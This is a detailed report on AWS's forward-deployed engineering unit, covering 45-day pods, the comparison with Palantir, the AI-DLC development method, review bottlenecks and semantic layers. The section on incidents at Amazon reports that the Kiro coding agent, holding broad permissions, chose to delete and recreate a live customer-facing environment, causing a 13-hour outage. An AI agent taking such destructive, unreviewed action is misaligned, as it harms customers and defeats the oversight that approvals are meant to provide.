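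| Pricing | Contracts, usually for several years, priced on the value Palantir expects to produce | Fixed price based on outcomes, according to Constellation Research |

Neither company charges by the hour, so each bears at least some of the cost when its engineers take longer than planned. This gives both a reason to reuse code. A consultancy that bills for time has less reason to, because it would spend money making code reusable and then have fewer hours to bill.

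The short stay is the biggest risk in AWS's version. Forty-five days is shorter than the eight to 12 weeks that Qureshi's colleagues sometimes spent just getting access to data. A company that already keeps its records on AWS will have fewer technical obstacles, but the department that controls the records can still refuse to share them.

A short stay also changes what engineers learn. An engineer who changes customers every 45 days could see eight in a year, whereas Qureshi spent a year with one. Engineers who see many customers can learn which chores they have in common, and AWS has hundreds of engineers who can share what they find, but 45 days leaves little time to learn how an aircraft factory works. AWS's feedback loop should therefore improve connectors, tests and security settings more than knowledge of particular industries, unless AWS keeps sending the same people to the same kind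 of company.

A company that leaves Palantir keeps its data but loses the platform. In principle, a company that leaves AWS can also take its code, but the Miami Herald's article warns that the pods build everything to run on AWS and that moving it elsewhere would mean starting again. Forrester groups Palantir and AWS together as suppliers that use embedded engineers to make their platforms harder to replace.

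### The dispute over "fake FDEs"

Employers have good reasons to use the title loosely. Fore reported that advertisements for forward-deployed engineers were up more than 1,000 percent in January to August 2026 from the same months of 2025, and that the median advertised salary was over $188,000, compared with about $145,000 for ordinary software engineers. Meurer finds that the job's duties differ greatly between teams.

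Ray Wang of Constellation Research, who complained of "fake FDEs", counts engineers as forward-deployed only if they also improve the supplier's product. That excludes sales staff, architects and "field CTOs" (technical executives who mostly advise customers).

People at Palantir make a similar distinction. In *Who are Palantir FDEs?*, a post on the company's forum, Denis asked whether the role was real or "an effective marketing myth". An employee with 14 years in the job replied that it is a way of developing products that involves the whole company, and was puzzled to see others simply renaming their sales engineers and consultants. "FDEing was never about last-mile delivery", the employee wrote. That definition excludes the work AWS's Brian Mitchell emphasized when introducing the new unit, saying of customers' AI projects that "it breaks at the last mile".

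Palantir's supporters don't judge its own history very strictly, though. If Hollands is right, the first forward-deployed engineers were solutions and integration engineers with a new name. Palantir's current advertisement compares the job to that of "a startup CTO" and includes discussing architecture, which sounds close to two of the roles Wang excludes. Another advertisement calls Palantir's version of the job "the blueprint", but the company has little basis for criticizing others for renaming their staff if it did so first. The engineers' daily work is a better test than their job title.

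AWS's job advertisement for a senior post largely supports its claim that these engineers are an extension of core engineering. AWS wants someone with the technical rigour of its own software developers who will write production code, design multi-agent systems, and set standards for testing and handling failures. The engineer is also asked to look for ways to expand the use of AI across the customer's organisation. This is partly sales work, but Palantir's field engineers also look for new uses of its platforms.

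There is less evidence that AWS meets Wang's main test. AWS tells its engineers in the job advertisement to "feed learnings back into AWS services and the FDE practice", but only at the end of the last duty listed. Most of the reusable work in the advertisement, such as patterns, mechanisms and accelerators, is meant to help the FDE unit itself. A good consultancy also passes its best methods on to the next team. Palantir went further by rotating its engineers between customer work and product work, which AWS doesn't mention in the advertisement.

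Constellation also doubted whether AWS's engineers would understand both the client's industry and the technology. None of the duties in the job listing requires experience in banking, health care or any other field. The closest duty is to bring clarity where "neither the business problem nor technology approach is fully defined". AWS may hire for industry knowledge in other jobs or rely on partners for it, and Mitchell said that partners would contribute some. The job requires travel 30 to 50 percent of the time, while Qureshi's colleagues spent three or four days a week with the customer. Some AWS customers will be close enough to need no travel, but a senior engineer who leads several projects at once will have less time to learn any one business.

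The AWS engineers in this advertisement are real engineers, but whether they are forward-deployed in Palantir's sense depends on what AWS's product teams do with the lessons they bring back. The best proof that they are would be a feature in an AWS service that began as one pod's work for one customer and that the next pod did not have to build again.

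## How a 45-day engagement runs and ends

A company that wants help from AWS FDE starts by contacting its AWS account team, the staff who already handle its business with Amazon. The work then follows a timetable AWS calls "AI 45", which allows 45 minutes to find an idea, 45 hours to try it out and 45 days to build it.

### The first 45 minutes and the next 45 hours

Suppose the insurer with the burst-pipe claims hires AWS. In the first 45 minutes, its managers and the AWS team choose a problem to solve. It should be narrow enough that they can build and test a solution in a short project, such as "settle burst-pipe claims under $5,000" rather than "use AI in claims." In 45 minutes, managers can choose among problems they already know, but they are unlikely to discover a new one. The Generative AI Innovation Center allowed several hours for its opening workshop.

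Accounts of the next 45 hours differ. Brian Mitchell told Constellation Research that they lead to a prototype. According to the Nigerian publication Marketing Edge, they are for finding out whether the customer has the data, infrastructure and security controls to make the idea work, and whether it makes economic sense. Both could be true, since building a rough version is a good way to find missing data. For example, testing an agent on ten real claims would soon reveal that the plumbers' invoices are in somebody's inbox. When Jonathan Allen described the method in Johannesburg in August, he mentioned the 45 minutes and the 45 days but not this stage.

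It is also unclear whether the 45 hours are working hours. They would take more than a working week at eight hours a day, but less than two days if counted continuously. This stage is the last chance to stop before the project becomes expensive. AWS charges a fixed price based on outcomes, so it has as much reason as the customer to drop a project whose data aren't ready. If AWS later publishes a success rate for its 45-day projects, it should also publish how many ideas it rejected at this stage, because a strict check would raise the rate.

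### Who is in the pod

Reuters reported that AWS aimed to send "five to six pods of engineers" to customers for 45 days at a time. Channel Dive and CIO Dive, which both interviewed Francessca Vasquez, instead described pods of five to six engineers. Quartz reported that each client would host one pod of about that size.

The second version is almost certainly right. Five or six pods in total would employ only about 30 engineers, but AWS started the unit with hundreds. Five or six pods per customer would mean about 30 engineers at each, so a unit of 300 could serve only ten customers at once. With one pod per customer, it could serve 50 or 60.

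If AWS means calendar days, a 45-day engagement has about 32 working days, so a pod supplies 160 to 190 person-days of engineering, about as much as one person does in eight or nine months. The pod's agents add to that. Taimur Rashid told CRN that the unit has both software engineers and scientists. According to the job advertisement on AbilityLinks, the senior engineer makes the main design decisions, coaches junior colleagues and helps clarify the business problem. At Palantir, clarifying the problem would be partly an Echo's job.

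Vasquez wrote in Amazon's announcement that the engineers work with the customer's business, engineering and security teams. At the insurer, claims handlers would explain which leaks they pay for, its engineers would provide access to the mainframe, and security staff would decide which records the agent may read. AWS promises to isolate the system in hardware, encrypt the data throughout and keep it under the customer's rules. These measures should make approval easier, but the security team still has to check them, and it can delay the project if it first hears of the agent in week five.

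The pod may not be on site every day. AWS asks its senior engineer to travel 30 to 50 percent of the time, which would be 10 to 16 days of a 32-day project if the engineer visited only that customer. The insurer should therefore free its experienced handlers especially on the days the engineer visits. Some of the engineers may come from a consulting firm, since Vasquez told Channel Dive that most customers would want a mixed pod.

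### From "days" to 90 days

AWS's public estimates became longer between June and November 2026.

| Date | Source | Time promised |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Vasquez, in Amazon's announcement | Deployments cut "from months to days" |
| 30 June | Mitchell, to Constellation Research | A 45-day engagement, longer or shorter depending on the use |
| By late July | Pinapala, on AWS's partner blog | Production systems "in days, not months" |
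| 19 August | Allen, quoted by Marketing Edge | 45 days to get into production |
| 29 November | Julia Chen, to Haranas | Production in 45 to 90 days |

AWS repeated the November range in the *Partner solutions* section of its partner blog and said that partners must meet the same standard as its own teams. The Generative AI Innovation Center used the 45-day figure before the unit existed, in the name of its "Quick Live in 45" programme. Forty-five days was the shortest project length in 2025, the normal length in June 2026, and the shortest again by November.

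The 45-day and 90-day figures may both be right. Vasquez calls the 45 days a "sprint", a term software teams use for a fixed period of work that is usually followed by another, so a 90-day project could be two sprints. In that case, a customer that expects a live system after 45 days could be only halfway there, so it should ask before signing what must work on day 45 and who pays if it doesn't.

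The insurer should also ask who decides that the system is ready. According to AWS's advertisement, its senior engineer defines the "production readiness criteria", which lets AWS set the standard for its own work. The insurer could add its own test. It might hold back 200 old claims from the pod and require the agent to agree with experienced handlers on at least 190 of them before the agent pays any claims.

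Joshua Bushman, a senior director at the technology supplier World Wide Technology, thinks 45 to 90 days is possible. He told Haranas that it "seems like a short time frame", but that customers will have made the big decisions before AWS's engineers arrive, including where the system will run and which AI model it will use. The model might be one from Anthropic or OpenAI, used through AWS's Bedrock service. Bushman's company has a reason to support the timetable, because it plans to apply for AWS's FDE Competency, which brings funding and introductions to customers.

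His argument is convincing, but it means the 45 days are only part of the wait. A company that spends four months choosing a model, agreeing a contract and getting permission to use its data will wait more than five months for a system built in 45 days. Bushman's examples are also decisions a technology department can largely make itself, unlike the insurer's payment cap or its rule on hidden leaks.

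### The handover

At the insurer, an engineer would go through AWS's three stages, from observer to co-builder to operator. She might first watch the pod connect the agent to the mainframe, then connect the photograph archive herself while the pod checked her work. By the last week, she would run the whole system, with the pod there only to answer questions. If the stages were equally long, each would take about 11 working days.

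The insurer would have to free its engineers for most of that time. This is hardest for companies with few engineers, which are also the ones that most need AWS's help. If the engineers attend only the weekly meeting, they will only have watched the work by the time the pod leaves.

The documents AWS leaves behind include runbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for operating a system and handling faults. If the photograph archive fails at night, the engineer on duty should be able to look up in the runbook how to restart the connection and where to send claims in the meantime. If the insurer replaces the archive two years later, the architecture documents should show which parts of the system need to change.

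Documents are less useful for unexpected problems. Suppose plumbers begin sending invoices in a new format and the agent misreads the date of the leak. Every connection still works, so nothing triggers an alert, but the agent starts refusing valid claims. One of the employees trained during the project, whom AWS calls "internal champions", will probably have to notice the pattern, find the cause and test a fix. The insurer should have at least two of these employees in case one leaves.

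The pod will probably miss some of the most useful lessons, because the first complaints about wrongly refused claims may arrive after its engineers have moved to another customer. The insurer could prepare by holding a rehearsal in the final week, in which the pod deliberately breaks part of a test copy and the insurer's engineers repair it using only the documents. It could also agree on a day three months later for the pod to return and review the complaints.

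Mitchell promised customers an exit strategy, although he also expected the teams to stay for further uses. Keeping them makes sense because the second project can reuse the mainframe connection and some of the security approvals, so it should start further ahead. The insurer can test how much its engineers have learned by letting them lead the second project while AWS only advises. If AWS still has to lead the third project as it led the first, the handover has failed, even if the systems work well.

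### Forrester's case for building the team in-house

Forrester's analyst calls embedded engineers training wheels, which implies that they should eventually leave. The analyst expects companies to need permanent teams of this kind, with their own employees answerable for results, and cites Pivotal Labs, a software consultancy that more than a decade ago worked beside its clients' product teams until the clients could manage without it.

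The main example is Uber, which sent about 30 of the engineers most skilled with AI to work in departments such as finance, legal and human resources. State of AI's *Uber's "Agentic Pods" Show What Happens When AI Moves Beyond Engineering* (2026) gives the schedule, based on a LinkedIn post by Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga:

- **Days 1 and 2:** the engineer watches an expert work, writes down the steps and asks questions.
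- **Day 3:** they choose what to automate, considering how often the task comes up, what it is worth and whether the data exist.
- **Days 4 and 5:** the engineer builds a working agent beside the person who does the job.
- **Days 6 to 9:** other people who do the same work try the agent.
- **Day 10:** the pod puts it into use.

Uber ran 16 of these pods in two months. A financial report that had taken two days now took ten minutes, and an analysis of how to divide money among 150 cities went from 15 hours to 30 minutes. Checks on marketing web pages went from two weeks to less than an hour. Naga published these time savings himself, and they don't show how often the agents made mistakes or whether staff were still using the agents months later.

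With about two engineers to a pod, Uber spent roughly 20 engineer-days on each, about a ninth of what AWS's pods supply. Uber's engineers already knew the company's systems, needed no contract, and could return when something broke. Nearly all of them were already using AI tools, and a slow or mistaken internal report is less serious than a wrongly refused insurance claim. The two projects are therefore not equally difficult, but the comparison shows how much time a company can save when its engineers already know its systems.

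Uber's pods spent twice as long testing with other staff as building. In the same proportions, an AWS pod would spend about 13 of its 32 working days on this testing. That would be sensible for the insurer, because an agent built with one claims handler may just reflect that handler's habits.

The best argument for an in-house team is that it can change how the work is done. State of AI reports that Uber gained most by redesigning whole workflows, which included removing approvals and retiring old software. An outside engineer can recommend that the insurer drop one of the three signatures it requires on a payment, but the insurer's own team can raise it again next month and is there to deal with the consequences.

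Forrester's analyst concedes that almost no company can yet staff a team like Uber's and that hiring outside engineers is the right answer for now. At the median advertised salary of $188,000, five forward-deployed engineers would cost $940,000 a year before benefits, which makes sense only for a company with a steady supply of projects. A company with one or two projects would do better to hire a pod, while a company with twenty could use AWS for the first and choose engineers to work beside the pod who would later start its own team.

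### Engagements for robots and other machines

At re:Invent in December 2026, AWS described a version of the service for physical AI. Alla Simoneau, who leads this work in AWS FDE, told Stevens that data, models and hardware must work as one system. She said her team works beside the customer's scientists and engineers for "call it 45 days". The interview appeared on theCUBE, a paid media partner of the conference.

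Simoneau's promise is more modest than the one for office software. She said the 45 days move a solution towards "something that can move into the real world", which falls short of a fleet of robots already at work. She also said that both sides agree on the problem beforehand, so here too some of the work happens before the 45 days begin.

The main extra task is deciding what runs on the machine and what runs in the cloud. Sri Elaprolu, who now directs AWS's Frontier AI science and engineering team, explained the rule in 凤凰网's *云计算大厂物理AI布局公开* (2026), a Chinese report from the conference. Tasks that need an immediate response should run on the robot, while training, large simulations and video storage can stay in the cloud.

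A hotel robot carrying towels along a corridor at 1.5 metres a second may have to stop for a child who runs out of a room. If it sends its video to a distant data centre and waits a fifth of a second for an answer, it travels another 30 centimetres before it begins to brake. The model that triggers the stop therefore has to run on the robot. But if the robot meets a folded banquet table it doesn't recognise, it can stop and send the images to the cloud, where the engineers can use them to improve the next version of the model.

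A robot has less computing power than a data centre, so the engineers have to shrink the model. They can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) or store the model's numbers less precisely (quantization). Either method can make the model less accurate, so the smaller version needs its own tests. Elaprolu said that even a leading model may need adjusting to a particular hotel's interior and tasks.

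Another difficulty is that a new robot has no data from the corridors it will work in, whereas an insurer has thousands of old claims. Engineers fill the gap with simulations and artificial data. In October AWS released a free set of tools for this work. *AWS, 제조·물류용 '피지컬 AI 툴체인' 공개⋯엔비디아 스택 결합* (최, 2026) describes the five steps they cover: making artificial data, training the model, testing it in simulation, installing it on the machine, and improving it with data from use. Customers can adopt the full set or add individual tools to their existing systems.

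These tools could save a pod several weeks of preparation, and AWS can draw on Amazon's experience with more than a million robots in its own operations. But the tools do less to speed up work on the machines. Elaprolu pointed out that a company going from one robot to 10,000 can expand its computing in the cloud but still has to build and install the additional robots.

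## How engineers and AI agents divide the work

In an AWS FDE project, AI agents draft the plans, code and tests, and people decide whether to accept them. This is what Amazon meant at the launch when it said that engineers "verify and guide". The pods follow a method called the AI-Driven Development Lifecycle (AI-DLC). AWS published it on 31 July 2025 and released free software for it on 29 November, according to AWS News Feed (2025). The method is therefore public, although the pods may use their own version.

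### The AI-DLC method

AWS's *Open-Sourcing Adaptive Workflows for AI-Driven Development Life Cycle (AI-DLC)* prescribes the same loop for every task at every stage, from listing requirements to releasing the software. A person sets the task, and the agent writes a plan and asks about anything unclear. The person answers, the agent revises the plan, and the person approves it. The agent then does the work and the person checks the result.

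The agent has to ask questions because AI models tend to guess. AWS's *Building with AI-DLC using Amazon Q Developer* warns that models "make assumptions and rush towards outcomes" unless instructed otherwise. The software therefore instructs the agent to ask the team multiple-choice questions, always with room for a different answer, and to follow up if two answers contradict each other.

Most software teams work in sprints, which usually last about two weeks. The developers plan the sprint and write the code, perhaps with an AI assistant. In AI-DLC, the agents write the first draft of everything, and the team works in "bolts" that last hours or days. Workshop Studio's *AI-DLC Core Framework*, a copy of AWS's training material, defines an "intent" as what the business wants and a "unit" as a part of the intent that is useful by itself. A bolt builds one unit or a piece of one.

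People also work together more than they would in a sprint. In a session called Mob Elaboration, the whole team goes through the agents' questions and proposals about what to build. In Mob Construction, the team settles technical choices as they arise. *AI-Driven Development Life Cycle*, the AWS post that introduced the method, presents this as a way to replace planning meetings and other routine work with quick decisions. A question that might wait three days in an inbox can get an answer in a minute. But the person who knows the answer has to be in the room, and a half-day session with eight people takes four person-days.

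The first version of AI-DLC had three phases: Inception, Construction and Operations. Version 2.4 has five, divided into 32 stages, according to AWS's *AI-DLC Workflows 2.4 · Blueprint v3*. The table summarises the phases from AWS's *The blueprint*.

| Phase | What the agents produce | What people approve |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization (3 stages) | Project folders, a scan of any existing code, a log | Nothing, because these stages run automatically |
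| Ideation (7) | A statement of the aim, a comparison of building with buying, a list of risks, a scope | Whether to go ahead, and with what |
| Inception (8) | Requirements, a design, a division into units, a plan of bolts | The requirements, the design and the order of work |
| Construction (7) | Detailed designs, code, tests, a quality report | The first bolt, and later bolts unless the team lets the agents continue alone |
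| Operation (7) | Release scripts, dashboards, alarms, load tests, plans for handling faults | The release and the arrangements for running the system |

Small jobs skip most of this. Fixing a bug in one file takes seven stages, and a prototype skips the Operation phase entirely.

AWS's *The method, the mind, and the machine* explains that a conventional program, not the AI model, decides which stage comes next. At the end of each stage, the program stops until a person approves the result or asks for changes. It logs each decision and rejects an approval if nobody has typed anything since it stopped. AWS believes this check prevents the "rubber-stamp and walk-away traps". It should keep an agent from moving on while the engineer is away. But an engineer can still approve a 40-page design without reading it, and the log will only confirm that someone was present.

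An AWS demonstration shows how easily this could happen. AWS engineers used AI-DLC to build a game in which the player ferries a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river. They typed "Continue" to approve the requirements, the list of stages, the plan for the code, and then the code itself, without asking for any changes. That may have been reasonable for a one-page game, but a full-length project has 29 stages after the automatic ones. A pod with 32 working days could therefore face nearly one approval a day, and more if it repeats the building stages for several units. AWS warns that developers "often drift into passive execution".

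The team can also choose fewer approvals. The first bolt builds a "walking skeleton", a very simple version that connects all the main parts, and a person must always approve it. The team then chooses once whether the agents should finish the rest alone or stop after every bolt. If the agents continue alone, they work in parallel on separate copies of the code, and a program merges only the copies that pass their tests. The agents can't change the plan while unsupervised.

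Agents also check each other's work. Two of the 14 agents in version 2.4 only review, and AWS instructs them to try to refute the work. They must support any objection with a failed test or similar evidence. Version 2.7.0 ties each review to the exact version the reviewer saw, according to NewReleases' *AI-DLC Workflow v2.7.0*, so an approval can't carry over to code that has changed since. By default, AWS runs the reviewers on a cheaper class of model than the agents that design and build. A customer whose system handles money should consider changing that setting.

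### One feature from request to launch

Suppose a car dealer with 12 showrooms wants a website agent to answer questions about its stock, such as whether there is a red hybrid under $25,000 within 30 miles. The dealer's staff and the pod would have to approve the work at seven points.

1. **The sales director approves the aim.** The agents turn a one-sentence request into a description of what the stock agent will do, and compare building it with buying a ready-made one. They suggest letting it negotiate prices. The director removes this.
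2. **The sales manager approves the requirements.** The agents ask what a customer should see if someone else has put down a deposit on a car. The manager chooses to show it as "reserved", because about one deposit in five falls through and a second buyer is worth having.
3. **The engineers and security staff approve the design.** The agents propose one unit that searches the stock, a second that interprets questions, and a third that passes customers to a salesperson. Security staff allow the stock agent to read the stock database but not customers' loan applications.
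4. **The engineers approve the first bolt.** It answers one kind of question for one showroom. An engineer notices that it still offers a car sold that morning, since the stock database updates only at night. The building agents connect it to the sales system too.
5. **The team decides whether the agents may continue alone.** It agrees, and they build the remaining parts in parallel.
6. **The engineers and the sales manager approve the test results.** The stock agent answers 291 of 300 old questions correctly. Of the nine mistakes, six confuse ordinary hybrids with plug-in ones, and three give a price that is too low. The manager is willing to launch with the first kind of mistake but not the second.
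7. **The sales director approves the launch.** The agents have prepared dashboards, alarms and a way to return to the old website. The director starts with two showrooms.

The fourth and sixth approvals are valuable because someone compared the agent's answers with what was happening in the showroom. The agents could have tested their code against the nightly database for weeks without finding a problem. The deposit rule in the second step would also have been easy to miss, because the software works with either choice.

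### AWS's tools for writing, running and watching agents

AWS announced several tools for this work at re:Invent. *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (Wheatley, 2026) covers the tools for writing and checking code, and *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) covers those for running and controlling agents.

| Tool | Use |
|---|---|
| Kiro | A coding agent that writes software and can also make changes to running systems |
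| Kiro Crews | A workspace in which coding agents learn from each other's successes and mistakes |
| Amplify | Helps developers build and release new applications |
| Project C2 | Looks for bugs by trying to prove that code does what its developers intended |
| Amazon Bedrock | Gives agents access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 |
| AWS Greenlight | Keeps running agents within set limits and on their task |
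| AWS Continuum | A security service that AWS has extended to agents and to the outside software a system depends on |
| AWS DevOps Agent | Helps engineers find the cause of faults in running systems |

A customer can use AI-DLC without Kiro. Version 2.7.0 also works with Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Cursor and opencode, none of which AWS makes. This flexibility is useful because a customer whose operating instructions assume one coding tool may have to rewrite them when that tool is discontinued. AWS has announced the end of support for Amazon Q Developer, the assistant it used for the river-crossing game.

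One of the tools, Project C2, reads the code and its documentation to work out what the software should do, then tries to prove mathematically that it always will. Where the proof fails, C2 writes a test to confirm the bug, rates how serious it is and suggests a fix. AWS tried it on 22 open-source projects. In a database used by payment systems, it found a bug that could have charged customers twice. Ordinary tests often miss such bugs, which appear only when several events happen in a rare order. But a proof doesn't show that the intended behavior is what the business needs. If the dealer's documents say that reserved cars should be hidden, C2 could prove that the website always hides them, and the sales manager would still be losing second buyers.

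AWS was offering C2 only to selected developers when it announced the tool, so pods can't yet count on having it in every project.

### Supervising the agents after launch

During the 45 days, the pod supervises agents that build software. After launch, the dealer has to supervise an agent that talks to its customers. AWS calls both "agents", but they need quite different supervision because an engineer can reject bad code before anyone uses it, while a customer sees a wrong answer immediately.

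Nobody can approve every answer either. If the dealer's agent answers 400 questions a day and gets 1 percent wrong, it makes four mistakes a day. A sales manager who reads 20 random answers a day will find about one mistake every five days. The manager could find more by reading the conversations most likely to have gone wrong, such as those where a customer complained or the agent quoted a price that differs from the one in the sales system.

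The dealer must therefore rely mainly on limits it sets in advance. It might let the agent read the stock list and hold a car for 24 hours, but give it no way to change a price. Neha Rungta, who directs applied science for AWS's identity service, said at re:Invent that "an agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." AWS Greenlight is meant to enforce such limits. The dealer should review them whenever it gives the agent a new task.

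In AI-DLC's last phase, other agents help maintain the running system. They check its logs and performance figures for signs of trouble and propose fixes, such as adding computing power or isolating a faulty part. Developers approve each fix before the agents apply it. After the pod leaves, the customer's own developers do this. If the dealer has only two developers, it needs to decide who may approve a fix on a Saturday, its busiest day.

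### Evidence that agents save time

Swami Sivasubramanian, AWS's vice president for agentic AI, introduced AI-DLC at an event in Bengaluru. In its notice of the event, Amazon claims the method condenses "months of work into days", but AWS has not published a controlled comparison to support this. The best evidence comes from studies of AI coding tools in general, which measure how much faster developers work but not whether AI-DLC adds anything.

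*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that someone normally reviews before merging. The average developer went from 21 merged pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, and the changes became larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

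AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same month, and estimated a 46 percent gain. Even this estimate is uncertain because the company did not assign the tools at random. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Conditions were also favourable, because the company gave its developers as much AI as they wanted.

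The company studied needed ten months to reach its target, and most of the improvement came as developers gained experience with the tools. AWS's engineers presumably have that experience already, but a customer's engineers won't get it in 45 days. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 percent in code projects begun since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. A pod should therefore work faster on a new stock agent than on the old sales system the agent has to connect to.

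A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found that much of the extra code never reaches users. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. Yet Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software. The researchers didn't estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, so the 180 and 30 percent figures don't cover quite the same tools. With agents that work alongside a developer, lines of code rose by 741 percent but releases by only 20 percent, according to IT Brew.

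Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. This is low enough that developers need both, so more AI produces little extra software unless people can also do more of their part. The researchers also found more new apps in four app stores but no increase in total use. The lack of extra use should worry AWS less, because a pod builds what a particular customer has asked for.

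### Review as the bottleneck in a 45-day project

Suppose a project would take 60 working days without agents, with 30 for writing code, 15 for reviewing and testing it, and 15 for waiting on data and decisions. If agents write the code three times as fast, the project still takes 40 days. The pod has only about 32 days, so it has to save another eight on reviewing, testing and waiting. Faster models won't shorten those steps much, and they would still take 30 days even if the agents wrote all the code instantly.

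Mob sessions should reduce the waiting. Reviewing is harder to shorten, especially if the agents write more code than people would have. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviews also became less detailed, with reviewers commenting on 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39 percent.

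The steady reversal rate suggests that this did little immediate damage, but a company reverses a change only after noticing a problem with it. The dealer might not notice for months that its agent never mentions cars at one showroom, because customers can't complain about cars they haven't heard of.

Other organisations don't all show the same decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI, and the median gap in review rates between these and the AI pull requests was 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more equally, which suggests that it came from a small number of prolific users, the kind of group that makes up a pod.

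Review also teaches customers how their system works. This matters especially to AWS's customers because their engineers didn't write the code they will have to run, and reading and questioning it is one of their main ways to learn. If the pod lets AI tools do the reviewing to finish on day 45, it may deliver a working system that nobody at the dealer understands.

AI reviewers can check the website's layout while the dealer's engineers concentrate on the code that calculates prices, reserves cars and handles personal data. Asking the agents for less code would also help. An agent can write a feature the dealer doesn't need in a few minutes, but someone has to review it, and the dealer then has to maintain it.

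### Incidents with AI coding tools at Amazon

Amazon has confirmed two incidents that involved AI tools, though it denies that AI caused either of them. The first was in December 2025. Four people told the Financial Times, as The Decoder reports, that AWS engineers let Kiro change a system used by customers. Kiro's plan was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. It affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

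Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the company argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the company had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. They added that these engineers didn't need the second person's approval that is normally required, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*.

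The two accounts are compatible. Kiro chose a destructive plan, and its permissions let it carry the plan out. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could also have deleted the system. But excessive permissions are more dangerous when an agent has them, because it can delete a live system before anyone has read its plan, while an engineer has time to reconsider.

AWS responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems. The Stack noted that AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. Employees also described an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

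The other confirmed incident was in Amazon's retail business, whose website and app had several outages in March 2026. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, none involved AI-written code, and AWS was not affected.

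Accounts of Amazon's response also conflict. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* reports that experienced staff would now have to review changes made with AI. Amazon denies adding any approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools, and says it updated its internal guidance. So the only change in approval rules that Amazon has confirmed is the peer review rule at AWS.

In the March incident, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. More review of AI-written code would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the information the tool relied on. A pod's customers face the same risk whenever their agents consult old documents. The dealer's agent, for example, could quote last year's warranty terms even if its code had no errors.

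## The knowledge graph left in the customer's account

AWS FDE installs a semantic layer, software that records what a company's data means, to keep agents from relying on outdated or ambiguous information. The layer runs in the customer's AWS account and stays there after the engineers leave. Brian Mitchell told Constellation Research that AWS intended to include this kind of context in "probably almost all" of its engagements.

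### Semantic layers, ontologies and knowledge graphs

A semantic layer connects the words people use at work to the tables where a company keeps its data. It also limits how a query may combine those tables, according to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn plain-language questions into database queries. If an airline manager asks how many flights were late, the layer supplies the airline's definition of "late" and identifies the columns that hold the scheduled and actual arrival times.

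An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things a business deals with and how they relate. An airline's ontology might state that every flight uses one aircraft and has one captain, without naming any particular flight. A knowledge graph adds the particular things and the links between them, such as flight 212 and its captain.

A company can use the graph without copying all its data into it. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build a semantic layer for agentic AI on AWS with Stardog* describes a design in which the data stay in the original databases and a semantic layer translates each of the agent's questions into a database query. When an airline enters a new departure time, the agent's next query therefore returns it, but somebody has to update the definitions and rules stored in the layer.

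### A captain, a flight and a rest rule

Suppose an airline's agent can use these six facts:

| Fact | Source |
|---|---|
| Captain Ortiz is on the roster for flight 212 | Crew system |
| Flight 212 uses a Boeing 737 | Fleet system |
| Captain Ortiz may fly 737s | Training records |
| Captain Ortiz finishes work at 20:00 on 13 May | Crew system |
| Captain Ortiz must report for flight 212 at 05:30 on 14 May | Crew system |
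| Pilots need 10 hours of rest between finishing work and reporting again | Rule in the graph |

A scheduler asks whether Captain Ortiz can fly flight 212. An agent with only the raw tables and the rule that pilots need 10 hours of rest checks the gap between flights. The captain's previous flight lands at 19:15 and flight 212 leaves 11 hours and 15 minutes later, at 06:30, so the agent answers yes.

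But a captain has work to do after landing and before take-off. An agent that uses the graph finds that the rest period starts when work ends and lasts until the next reporting time. That is only nine and a half hours, so the agent answers no. A good model might find the same definition in the operations manual, but with the graph the model doesn't have to look it up again for every question.

### How engineers and AI build the graph

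AWS engineers, including one from the Generative AI Innovation Center, explained on the company's database blog how to build such a layer. The pods may work differently, but the post covers most of the steps that Amazon listed when it launched the unit.

The software first connects to the company's data catalogue, a list of its databases, tables and columns, and arranges the entries in a graph. It then samples the data to work out what the columns mean. In AWS's example, one column contains codes such as SHIP and CANC, and another contains "Shipped" and "Cancelled". An AI model proposes that the second column spells out the codes in the first and gives the link a confidence score of 0.95. The model also suggests a plain business term for each column and combines terms with the same meaning, so "rgn_code" and "territory_id" both link to the sales region.

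AWS's engineers say this approach automates "the foundational 80%" of the work. The older method, in which experts agree on an ontology in workshops before anyone connects it to data, often takes months or years, which is too long for a 45-day engagement.

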